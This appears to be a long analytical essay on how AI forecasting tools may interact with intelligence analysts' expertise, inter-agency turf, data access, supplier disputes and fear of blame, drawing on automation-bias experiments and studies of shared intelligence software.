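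Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the reverse in 2019. Ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it. The two results are compatible, because most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. But the US national security professionals in the study, who made forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This is the most direct evidence that professional experience can lead people to discount good advice, although it predates today's AI systems.

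Knowledge of AI matters as well as knowledge of the subject. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. However, only 25 people answered the study's AI knowledge questions correctly, so the results for the most knowledgeable group describe enthusiasts and regular users better than experts.

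The closest recent substitute for a study of intelligence analysts tested officers in training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's from its wings and tail, which were often partly hidden. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, whether they attributed it to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing.

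| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | −6.9% | +26.6% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it. The practice rounds point to another possible explanation. The public participants got 52% right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets could do the task, and may have changed fewer answers because their initial answers were better, whatever they thought of AI.

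The design had as many conditions with wrong advice as with right advice. If those conditions came up equally often, the advice would have contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time, regardless of the participant's skill. Assuming that people changed their answers only when contradicted, the cadets gave way in about 28% of disagreements and the public in about 46%. Equal frequency would also make the advice no more accurate than a coin toss, so a cadet who refused all of it would have lost nothing. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, refusing all the advice would lead to avoidable errors. The rate of changed answers alone therefore can't distinguish good judgment from obstinacy.

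The comparison also has smaller problems. Only 45% of the invited cadets took part, and 72% of those who did were men, compared with 43% of the public group. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI tools spread quickly in that time. The experimenters also controlled the advice and only labeled it as coming from an AI. Still, both groups changed their answers most often when the researchers attributed the advice to a well-tested AI, and least often when they attributed it to a human analyst still in training. Among the young public participants, those differences were too small to rule out chance. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

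A study of soldiers, discussed in the Schneier on Security post *AI for Military Support* (2026), also seems to point toward skepticism. According to one reader's comment on the post, high stakes made the soldiers warier of the algorithm, and explanations reduced their aversion. Another reader wondered whether the soldiers would have behaved the same way without researchers watching, which is a fair question about cadets too.

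No public experiment appears to have scored forecasts that working intelligence analysts made with a current AI system. The nearest evidence from their workplace is about managers. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that managers in American and Australian agencies had banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because of doubts that it added anything to the work of highly trained analysts with deep knowledge of their subjects. The national security professionals in Logg's experiment had acted on the same doubt. The agencies had other reasons for caution, including the technology's flaws and unclear legal guidance, and the CIA's leaders have since become much more enthusiastic.

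Trusting a machine too much or too little can kill people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes harms from excessive reliance that range from false legal accusations to death. As an example of too little trust, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

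### Two desks, one forecast

Suppose country X matters a great deal to Washington and has ten CIA analysts, each with a specialty, while country Y gets half of one analyst's time, as Johnston recalls Tunisia did at the CIA for a period before the Arab Spring. On the same morning, the same tool gives each country's government a 70% chance of falling within six months.

X's desk examines the forecast critically. The army specialist finds that two of the reports behind it come from a general who exaggerates. The economist thinks the tool may be right, because reserves are running out. But the desk has written for years that the army is loyal, and it would have to explain a change of line if it accepted the 70% forecast. Its draft probably says "unlikely." The desk has caught a serious error if the tool misinterpreted the general's reports, but it has dismissed a good warning if the tool detected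 something about bread prices that falls outside all ten specialties.

Y's analyst has about twenty hours a week for the country. Tracing the forecast back to its sources would take a day or two, and no colleague nearby knows Y's army. The analyst may not read the local language either. The interviewer in the Statecraft conversation repeats a complaint that American officials at several Central Asian embassies spoke poor Russian and none of the local languages. So the analyst reads the tool's explanation, finds nothing to object to, and writes that the predicted event is "likely."

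Analysts may override AI forecasts more often on heavily staffed accounts and accept them unchecked more often on thinly staffed ones, but this is an inference, and nobody has published observations of it in an agency. The experiments support it only indirectly, since the people who were good at identifying aircraft changed fewer answers and the national security professionals discounted advice. There could also be exceptions. A specialist who already expects X's government to fall may welcome a forecast that agrees, and a lone analyst may be too cautious to put a machine's figure in writing.

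A good record would not necessarily make the thin desk safer either. Kahn and colleagues quote a research review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose that one of the tool's forecasts on Y comes due each month and that 95% of them are right. The tool will be wrong about once every twenty months, so an analyst who stays two or three years will see one or two mistakes on average. An analyst who sees a mistake in the first month may give up on the tool, if Dietvorst's result holds here. An analyst who sees none for two years may stop checking. The two would trust the same tool differently because of luck.

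A tool also has the most to offer on a thinly staffed desk. The foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, argues that AI can give analysts quick access to a far wider range of data, and that without it they risk being overwhelmed by data and missing emerging risks. In the interview, Johnston similarly says he would use technology to cover more of the world, and suggests that public prediction markets could help train AI agents that alert analysts. A tool could produce a weekly forecast for every country that nobody has time to watch, which no agency could afford to have people do.

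But those forecasts would need checking because the events are rare. Suppose the governments of five out of 100 such countries fall in six months. A tool that flags four of the five, and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 95, will raise about 14 alarms, of which four are real. An analyst who accepts every alarm will be wrong about seven times in ten, while one who dismisses them all will miss the four collapses the tool flagged. A few hours of expert checking per alarm would be very useful, and the agency could provide them by lending Y's analyst someone from X's desk for a day when an alarm comes in. According to Johnston, extra people now usually arrive after the crisis has begun.

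Even an accurate warning may not satisfy anyone. Johnston says the agencies had told officials for ten years that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, was weak, and were still blamed for not predicting the day he would fall.

### What analysts and engineers cannot check

AI divides the work in a second way, between the people who know the country and the people who build or run the model. Johnston predicted this problem in 2005, writing that computer scientists, rather than historians or chemists, would build the "historical decision aid" and the chemists' expert system. They would consult the specialists and then write the code according to the habits of their own field.

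That has partly changed, because engineers no longer write out each rule of reasoning. A language model learns economics and history from what economists and historians have written. Engineers still choose which databases the system searches, how it ranks the results, which model it uses and what instructions it follows. If they told a warning tool to favor the status quo, as Metaculus tells its bots, they would in effect be deciding how many surprises it should miss. An analyst who sees only "12%" cannot tell whether the number reflects the evidence or the instruction.

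Analysts also cannot usually see how the tool scored on questions like theirs, or whether last week's update changed its behavior. Engineers can measure whether a search returns the relevant reports, but have no way to know that X's colonels complain every winter without acting. Suppose a source in X's interior ministry turns out to be a fabricator, but his old reports remain in the index. The analyst would reject those reports but sees only the forecast, while the engineer sees the reports but has no reason to doubt them. Each may reasonably assume that the other has checked.

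Several recent works try to close this gap from the analysts' side. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) calls the case for training analysts in AI "pressing." Horowitz thinks the cadet study suggests that training could reduce automation bias in the military. But if over-reliance is highest among people with a little knowledge of AI, as Horowitz and Kahn found, a half-day course could make wary analysts too trusting. The agencies could easily test this by giving analysts a set of right and wrong forecasts before and after the course and counting how often they accept each kind.

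Explanations from the tool may not correct misplaced trust either. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase it, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the research they cite, designs that make users check the output independently work best. For X's forecast, the tool could show the five reports that mattered most, with the collecting agency's current view of each source, before showing the probability.

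Vogel (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis* that agencies need to consider the human side of analysis before they design and deploy AI tools. A British government guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, warns against measuring a tool's effect only in clean laboratory conditions, because actual use is messy and hard to understand.

Johnston's solution was for agencies to employ methodologists, who would act as in-house consultants to teams of analysts and develop and test methods for intelligence. Their role would resemble that of epidemiologists in medicine, who advise on a study's methods without being experts in the particular disease. A methodologist could ask the engineer about the index and the analyst about the interior ministry source, and notice that neither had checked it. This seems more promising than teaching every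 analyst some engineering, although a draft might then need one more person's agreement.

### How juniors will learn

Analysts need expertise to challenge a tool, and today's specialists gained theirs by doing work that the tools are now taking over. Defense One reports that Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects the agency's AI coworkers to help with "basic tasks." Some basic tasks teach analysts nothing. Johnston would happily automate form-filling, for example, so that analysts could learn a language or spend time in the country they cover. But new analysts build up a store of cases by reading many dull reports and writing poor first drafts, which may look just as basic.

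In the Statecraft interview, Johnston says experts improve after roughly 10,000 cases. An analyst who weighs 20 reports a day for 240 days a year reaches that number in about two years. If a tool sorts the reports and passes on the five it ranks most relevant each day, the same analyst needs more than eight years. The analyst also sees few ordinary reports and so has less sense of what is normal. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has established what counts as a case in intelligence analysis or how many an analyst needs.

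Some writers think the loss is already a danger. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, which warned that juniors may lose contact with their mentors, adds that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Juniors are the least able to spot these. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar argument about military commanders, whose ability to take in a situation at a glance develops through practice and needs experience to maintain. They expect deference to machines to erode this ability, and shared models to reduce the variety of views that lets people notice what a model has missed. Both works reason from how judgment develops, and neither measures analysts or officers before and after AI.

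Martin's article in *Studies in Intelligence* gives a reason to take the risk seriously even without measurements. It divides the work that policymakers delegate into "sensing" and "sense-making," or collection and processing. If AI does much of the processing, policymakers can increasingly delegate that part directly to a machine, but they still need analysts who can tell when the machine is wrong. A manager can supervise a junior analyst's draft because the manager has written many, but a junior who has only ever approved drafts would supervise the machine without that experience.

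Keeping junior analysts away from the tools would also have drawbacks. Schlickenmaier's warning about obsolescence applies here too, and recruits will have used AI since school. Analysts could also learn better from machines than under the present system, in which much depends on having a good mentor. Johnston's book includes an analysis of many earlier studies that found instructional technology effective. A training program could give a new analyst the reports that were available on a hundred past crises, ask for a probability in each and reveal the outcome at once. On the job, the analyst might wait six months to learn each outcome.

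The disagreement is mostly about whether analysts see the tool's estimate before or after making their own. In Johnston's account of apprenticeship, the decisive stage comes when journeymen move from matching learned patterns to making predictions and testing them against events. A junior analyst who sees the tool's 70% estimate first never makes the prediction. Having to write down a number and a reason before opening the tool ensures that the analyst makes one, but it takes perhaps twenty minutes per question, and managers who count published items will be tempted to save that time.

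## How does turf decide which tools survive?

Even if an AI tool forecasts well and the analysts who try it like it, it may disappear because adopting it would take control away from some office. Turf is the control over subjects, data, tools, budgets and access to policymakers that an office defends against others. There seems to be no public fieldwork on turf fights over AI forecasts, but researchers have studied earlier software that several offices were supposed to share, and some of their findings probably apply to AI tools.

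### A successful demonstration

In the mid-2000s, a government program was developing tools to help intelligence agencies work together, but analysts weren't adopting them as quickly as its managers expected. Turnley and McNamara (2007) studied why in *An Ethnographic Study of Culture and Collaborative Technology in the Intelligence Community*. For part of their fieldwork, they spent more than 40 hours at a California military facility with about 15 people from five companies and a military sponsor who were demonstrating a tool called INTEGRATE.

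Before INTEGRATE, a platform such as an aircraft carried one type of sensor. INTEGRATE let one analyst direct different types of sensors on the same platform and receive all their data in one place. It also checked the data from each sensor against data from the others, which reduced uncertainty.

Suppose one unit has always controlled the camera over country X's capital and another the radio receiver. Once both devices are on one aircraft, someone has to decide whether it circles the barracks or the telephone exchange. The unit that loses that decision can no longer be sure of answering its own commander's questions. Its specialists may also lose standing, because the software reduces the training needed to interpret some signals. The merged report comes from whoever sits at the shared console, so that person's office gets the credit.

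Turnley and McNamara concluded that sensors and the knowledge they produce give an organization power, and that people who give them up expect great difficulty getting them back. The developers had treated the tool as hardware and software and had not considered this. A demonstration could show that the tool worked but not, as Turnley and McNamara put it, "if the tool would be used," because nobody has to give up a sensor for a demonstration.

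However, they watched the developers but not the units that would have had to share the sensors, and they did not follow the tool after the demonstration, so their warning about INTEGRATE is a prediction.

### Why analysts said they did not collaborate

Turnley and McNamara had more direct evidence from the other part of the study, at an unnamed agency in Washington. They worked with about 50 people, interviewed 30 and formally observed the work for about 40 hours. The analysts gave several reasons for not collaborating. Some said intelligence attracts introverts. Others said that experts feel personally responsible for their subject and want to control what people write about it, that the agency rewarded individual achievement, or that it was hard to find out who else knew about a topic. Analysts also blamed turf wars, which Turnley and McNamara trace to bureaucracy, classification rules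 and the punishments for breaking them.

Analysts identified most strongly with their division, a small unit several levels below the agency's director. They also belonged to an office, a directorate, an agency and the wider intelligence community, and what helped one of these groups could hurt another. Nolan's colleagues at the National Counterterrorism Center similarly put their home agencies first. If an analyst shares a good idea with another agency, the intelligence community gains, but the analyst's division may lose an item in the President's Daily Brief.

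Turnley and McNamara expected to find that tools make it easier for people to do what they already have reasons to do, but do not create those reasons. They say they proved this, which is too strong a claim for a study of two settings with no comparison group. Still, what happened to two larger systems fits the idea fairly well.

### A-Space and Intellipedia

Intellipedia began in 2005 as a version of Wikipedia for people with security clearances. A-Space, the online workspace in Dixon's study, opened in 2008 and worked more like Facebook. ODNI sponsored it and the Defense Intelligence Agency managed it. With few exceptions, only analysts could join, which is partly why it could carry reports too sensitive for Intellipedia.

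That access was a large part of A-Space's appeal. Dixon found that teams at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had been keeping highly classified papers on their own drives because they had nowhere to post them. One analyst said A-Space had "opened people's personal shoebox." A question from one DIA analyst drew 33 responses from 16 organizations.

Yet the analysts seldom used A-Space to write or coordinate finished intelligence, although the software allowed both. One had posted a draft for coordination that colleagues opened 156 times and answered six times. Another was wary of writing together because it was unclear "whose changes get made." Dixon suggests this was because analysts could start discussions themselves, but their superiors controlled the production process. Joint writing also raised a question that discussion did not, which was who owned the result. A few enthusiasts did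 it anyway. One had written 11 items for the agency's daily digest, three of them with authors from other agencies.

More than 500 of the agency's roughly 1,000 registered users had never started or answered a discussion, created a workspace or posted a document. Some managers had ordered their analysts to get accounts. Dixon did not interview any of these silent users, and some may have been reading regularly.

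Treverton (2016), in *New Tools for Collaboration*, gives the view from the CIA. Of 142 CIA employees who answered a survey, 140 used the agency's own instant messaging program every day. The tools they shared with other agencies did much worse:

| Shared tool | What it was for | Never used it, out of 142 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intellipedia | Encyclopedia | 11 (8%) |
| Intelink blogs | Blogs | 41 (29%) |
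| eChirp | Short public messages, like Twitter | 82 (58%) |
| A-Space | Analysts' workspace | 93 (65%) |
| Jabber | Instant messaging | 107 (75%) |

Jabber did the same job as the CIA's internal program, so a dislike of instant messaging cannot explain the difference in their use. Part of the difference has nothing to do with turf, since most people mainly message colleagues down the hall. The shared tools also required extra passwords, and some were clumsy. But Treverton ranks these difficulties below the lack of incentives. One CIA blogger described himself as "practically unpromotable." A former government employee recalled losing a leadership post for collaborating too much, after a manager asked, "if everyone else knows this stuff, why do I need you?" Another blogger said people feared that a different agency would publish first on "our" topic.

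Intellipedia did best at the CIA, and Treverton suggests this may be because its main advocates worked there. But 74 of the 142 only read it. Treverton also found almost no senior officers who used the shared tools. He posted some of his surveys on those tools, so he had to guard against a sample of enthusiasts.

Information-sharing software caught on when it solved an immediate problem and threatened nobody. Use of Inteldocs, a file-sharing system, rose sharply after the Pentagon restricted USB drives following the WikiLeaks disclosures. If that pattern holds, an AI translator should spread more easily than a shared AI forecast, because a translation does not compete with anyone's judgment.

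### Which reports may the AI read?

An AI forecast would be most useful if the system could read everything the agencies know about the subject. But many reports are originator-controlled, which means that the agency that produced a report decides who else may see it or quote from it. A-Space had exemptions from many of these controls. When its managers wanted to admit people who were not analysts, agencies worried about extending the exemptions to so many people, and the change stalled for more than a year. The compromise of July 2013 opened A-Space to more people but allowed originator-controlled material only in closed workspaces.

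The same dispute is likely to come up with AI, because the CIA's strategists expect AI to become a real collaborator only after agencies connect their data. Grunspan and colleagues include integrated datasets and digital identity verification systems in that stage. Ratcliffe says the CIA is running an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize and connect its own holdings. That sprint would not give the CIA's tool access to the NSA's intercepts, or the State Department's tool access to the CIA's sources.

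This example shows why access matters. Suppose the chance that X's government falls starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. An intercepted call doubles the odds, a CIA source in the interior ministry triples them, and a satellite image of quiet barracks halves them. If the three are independent, the combined odds are 2 × 3 × ½ = 3 to 1.

| What the tool can read | Odds that the government falls | Forecast | Official wording |
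| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three reports | 3 to 1 | 75% | Likely |
| Everything except the CIA source | 1 to 1 | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Everything except the satellite image | 6 to 1 | 86% | Very likely |

Analysts from three agencies could bring these three forecasts from one tool to the same coordination meeting. They would seem to disagree about X when only their permissions differed, and the CIA's analyst might not be allowed to explain why.

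If the tool reads everything and shows everyone the same number, that number can reveal a secret. When it rises from 50% to 75% overnight, the odds have tripled, and a State Department analyst can infer that a strong new report has arrived. By asking about the army, then the palace guard, then the interior ministry, the analyst might learn roughly where the source works. The officer who runs the source would have good reason to object.

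As a compromise, the tool could use only what its user may read and, when restricted reports would substantially change the answer, display a notice with the name of an office to call. The notice would still reveal that restricted reports exist, but not their contents. Whether any agency has built this is not public.

### Who sees the questions?

Shared systems also record what their users do. A-Space could send an email alert whenever a chosen person posted, and Dixon found that some senior analysts used this to follow their subordinates. "My boss gets emails alerts when I post," one analyst said, adding that the boss complained about the time. Treverton notes that the agencies can track exactly what happens on their collaborative tools, and presents this as an advantage over private companies because it allows detailed measurement.

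In *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021) used interviews to examine how AI could change management, collaboration, transparency and accountability. They connect monitoring to "algorithmic management," in which software tracks people's work and helps to direct and evaluate it. They also draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that privacy depends on context, so people may accept one use of information about them and object to another. Intelligence employees already accept monitoring as a condition of their clearances, under rules that differ by agency. An analyst might accept security officers checking a log for leaks but object to a manager using the same log in a performance review. Vogel and colleagues cite research that new themes can stop appearing after as few as six interviews, though a study of that size can identify a worry without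 showing how many analysts share it.

Analysts would probably worry more about an AI system's log than about a list of A-Space posts. An analyst chooses what to post, but a chatbot's log also holds basic questions, abandoned ideas and requests for the best case against the agency's position. If the office that promotes analysts can read the log, they may stop asking such questions, which are among the most useful. If another agency runs the system, its staff could see that the CIA has begun asking about a coup and publish first. Agencies could limit these risks by deciding in advance who may read the logs and for what purpose, and by telling analysts the rules.

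### Whose name and whose budget?

Analysts and their offices want credit for their assessments, and a shared tool makes that credit harder to assign. Treverton describes Living Intelligence, a prototype from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that would replace the agencies' separate reports with one continuously updated page per topic. Icons would light up or turn gray to show which agencies had checked and cleared each contribution. Living Intelligence was still mostly an idea at the time of his report.

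The same labels could work for an AI forecast. If a CIA source changed the forecast most, the page could credit the CIA for the source, the NSA for the intercept and the analyst for checking the result. Treverton found a similar approach at *The New York Times*, where most bylines named several authors and managers tried to measure contributions instead of counting solo articles. An agency that gets no credit for supplying data to another office's AI has little reason to continue unless ordered to.

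Funding is a separate problem after the trial ends. The classified prediction market had no permanent owner when its funding ran out. Treverton thought tight budgets might push agencies to share platforms, but could also lead them to retreat to their core missions and treat shared tools as luxuries. When money was plentiful, agencies built so many of their own tools that employees didn't know which to use.

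The CIA may be entering another such period. Ratcliffe says buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. Under a new framework, the CIA made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. The CIA says the framework also gives it clear ways to bring in prototypes quickly. Speed helps when models improve every few months. But each successful trial needs an office that will pay for the tool, update it and answer for it, and Ratcliffe's speech did not explain how the agency chooses that office.

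Suppliers can influence which tools survive by offering discounts. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that Amazon is offering the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work to its cloud. According to Amazon, the CIA plans to use the program. The credits remove much of the cost of switching to Amazon, but an office that accepts them may later find it expensive to leave.

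### The CIA redraws its own boundaries

The framework is part of a reorganization that changed who controls technology at the CIA. The old Directorate of Digital Innovation had combined computer systems, data, cyber espionage and the collection of public information. CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* explains that putting the senior digital officers in one directorate gave them more direct influence over technology across the agency.

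Ratcliffe has since undone some of this. The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* reports that the Center for Cyber Intelligence left the directorate in October 2025 and became a mission center with more resources. In 2026 the rest of the directorate became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and has no responsibility for offensive cyber operations or public sources. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.

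Ratcliffe says this is more than "redrawn lines on an org chart," and for AI tools he is probably right. A directorate that concentrates on infrastructure may connect the agency's data faster. But the people who run the data systems are now in a different part of the agency from those who collect public information, which is the easiest material to give an AI because it has the fewest restrictions. He also says the agency has delegated purchasing decisions to the lowest possible level. That lets one office buy what it needs, but another may buy something incompatible.

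Analysts may also be losing influence to the people who run operations. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reports that the CIA has turned toward offensive work and that its analysts have noticed the change. This is one trade publication's account, but it fits a speech in which Ratcliffe's main examples of success were operations in Venezuela and Iran. If he judges AI by how well it helps officers find people, a tool that improves forecasts by a few points will have trouble competing for money.

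### When a company has turf too

An agency that rents an AI model shares control of it with the company that makes it. In April 2026 Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and wanted several suppliers. He did not name a company, but Defense One noted that the Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

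Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides what a model may be used for. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) reports that the government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile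 governments. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools.

The courts disagreed about the government's actions. In August a federal judge in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different law, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its systems. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani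 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Both sides had a reasonable concern. A military that relies on a model needs to know it will work during a crisis, and a company may not want its product used for things it considers dangerous. The result for analysis is another boundary between agencies. The NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency belong to the Defense Department, while the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau do not. As the rulings stood in September, a forecasting tool built on Claude could be allowed on one side and barred on the other, so the agencies could not all use it to discuss X.

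Using several suppliers reduces the risk that one company's decision, or one minister's, will shut a tool down, and makes agencies less likely to mistake one model's error for agreement among many analysts. But someone has to test each model separately. If the desk on X has scored 50 forecasts from one model and then has to replace it, those scores are of little use in judging the new one. Testing also depends on what suppliers will disclose. Just Security, a publication on national security law and policy, argues that analysts must understand the training data, biases and failure modes of the proprietary systems they rely on. The agency can measure failures itself, but it can learn about the training data only if the company agrees to share that information or the contract requires it.

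### What turf protects

Some of these barriers are useful. Congress requires competitive analysis because a single office can be wrong. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the majority's view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It could do so because it had its own analysts and the right to print a dissent.

Suppose three agencies each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. All three will be wrong together about 3% of the time, leaving a policymaker with no correct view. If they all adopt one shared tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the policymaker will have no correct view 10% of the time. But the policymaker also has to recognize the correct view. Someone who simply follows the majority will be wrong about 22% of the time, and would do better with the shared tool. Separate assessments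 are therefore most valuable when the policymaker reads the dissent and its reasons. Real agencies read many of the same reports, so their errors overlap and the benefit is smaller.

Restrictions on sharing also protect people. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader of a report has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a year. With 20 readers, the risk of a leak is about 0.02%. With 10,000 readers, roughly the number registered on A-Space in 2009, it is nearly 10%. The person at risk may be an official inside country X's interior ministry. An AI system with access to every compartment would also be a very attractive target for a foreign spy.

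These arguments justify separate judgments and limits on access to sources, but not hiding a draft so that another agency cannot publish first, or refusing to say how accurate an office's tool has been. Each agency could run its own model on its own reports, record its forecast on X before seeing the others', and then share it. The agencies could also share their tools' average Brier scores, grouping small or sensitive topics together so that the scores revealed little about sources. The offices with the worst scores would presumably be the least willing to take part.

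## How does fear of blame push analysts toward or away from a machine?

An office that publishes its forecasting scores takes a risk, because people notice a bad score more than a good one. Hood's *The Blame Game* argues that this negativity bias makes officials behave defensively, and that avoiding blame is a permanent part of how public bodies work. An AI tool changes an analyst's risk of blame, because having followed it can excuse a mistake or make the mistake look worse.

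### How officials avoid blame

Some officials try to avoid blame by spinning the story or keeping quiet until attention moves on. Others assign responsibility to a different unit or person. Officials can also change the work itself, for example by writing strict protocols that give anyone who followed them a defense, or by deciding in a group so that no member stands out. Agencies have good reasons to coordinate intelligence drafts, but doing so also keeps any one analyst from standing out.

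AI tools fit easily into these habits. A director who announces that analysts must check everything the AI writes makes them responsible for its errors. A rule that every draft about a possible coup must include the approved tool's estimate gives those analysts a defense against blame. With enough such rules, an agency can end up like the organizations Hood studied, whose "procedures seem to ensure that no one is responsible for anything."

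But the same rules may also be sensible, since checking AI output is good practice no matter whom it protects. Boerbaitz, in a review also titled *The Blame Game*, points out that it is hard to prove why an official reorganized an office, because the official will always give a public-spirited reason, which may be true. Hood thinks that a defensive reform can improve an organization.

### Blame for silence, then for alarm

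Critics attack intelligence agencies for opposite errors. After September 11, they faulted the agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, they faulted them for reading too much into the evidence. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong." An agency that has just missed an attack lowers its threshold for warning, issues too many warnings, gets a reputation for false alarms, and raises the threshold again.

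Moving the threshold does not make anyone better at telling danger from safety. Imagine 50 stable governments and 50 unstable ones, and two equally skilled analysts. (Suppose the evidence for each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves are one standard deviation apart.)

| Analyst | Unstable governments caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns readily, after criticism for a miss | 42 | 25 |
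| Warns reluctantly, after criticism for a false alarm | 25 | 8 |
| Better at telling them apart (curves two deviations apart) | 42 | 8 |

Political criticism moves an agency back and forth between the first two rows. Reaching the third row takes better evidence, training or methods, possibly including AI. Tetlock and Mellers stress that nobody knows how far the agencies are from the best achievable accuracy, or can find out while critics judge them one failure at a time.

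Hindsight makes the criticism harsher. People who know that an event happened tend to exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming, and they judge a decision more by its outcome than by the care that went into it. Even a correct warning may not help if it comes at the wrong time. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston says that policymakers can do nothing with ten years' notice or 24 hours' notice, and that two to three weeks is ideal.

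Analysts can protect themselves with vague wording. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical passage predicting that North Korea will probably continue its usual threats, but that a new leader could bring a sharp change toward either confrontation or conciliation. An analyst who wrote this could claim to have been right whether the new leader attacked Seoul, opened the economy or did nothing new. Directive 203 now ties words like "likely" to ranges of probability, but analysts can still leave the event itself undefined.

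### Judging the method or the result

Process accountability means judging people by whether they followed a sound method, and outcome accountability means judging them by whether they turned out right. Psychologists have often preferred process accountability because they think fear of a bad result makes people defensive and less thoughtful. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that analysts, too, are often judged more on following procedures than on accuracy, on the assumption that the procedures will lead to accurate analysis.

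In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested the assumption during the last year of IARPA's forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, or both equally. All took the same 90-minute forecasting training. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

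People in the outcome group received a Brier score each time a question closed. People in the process group received a monthly score, half of which came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The other half measured activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many news links they opened. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the average. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are halved to match the Brier scores quoted earlier.

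| What forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Process | 0.165 |
| Process and accuracy equally | 0.149 |
| Accuracy | 0.139 |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the ten months, which suggests that its members were learning from results. In a separate comparison, a group with no accountability and no feedback scored 0.206, against 0.141 for an outcome group. Chang and colleagues warn that those two groups were not well matched.

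Process accountability had one clear benefit. Forecasters who read an explanation by someone in the process group changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes usually helped, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation, so the process group was more persuasive but did not give better advice to the readers it persuaded.

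The differences were modest, and smaller for individuals than for group averages. On one of the two measures of individual accuracy, the process and outcome groups did not differ significantly. More people also dropped out of the process group. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed, compared with 86% of the outcome group. The experiment differs from an intelligence agency most in its stakes, since a volunteer with a bad Brier score only fell in the rankings, while an analyst who misses an attack may have to explain it to Congress.

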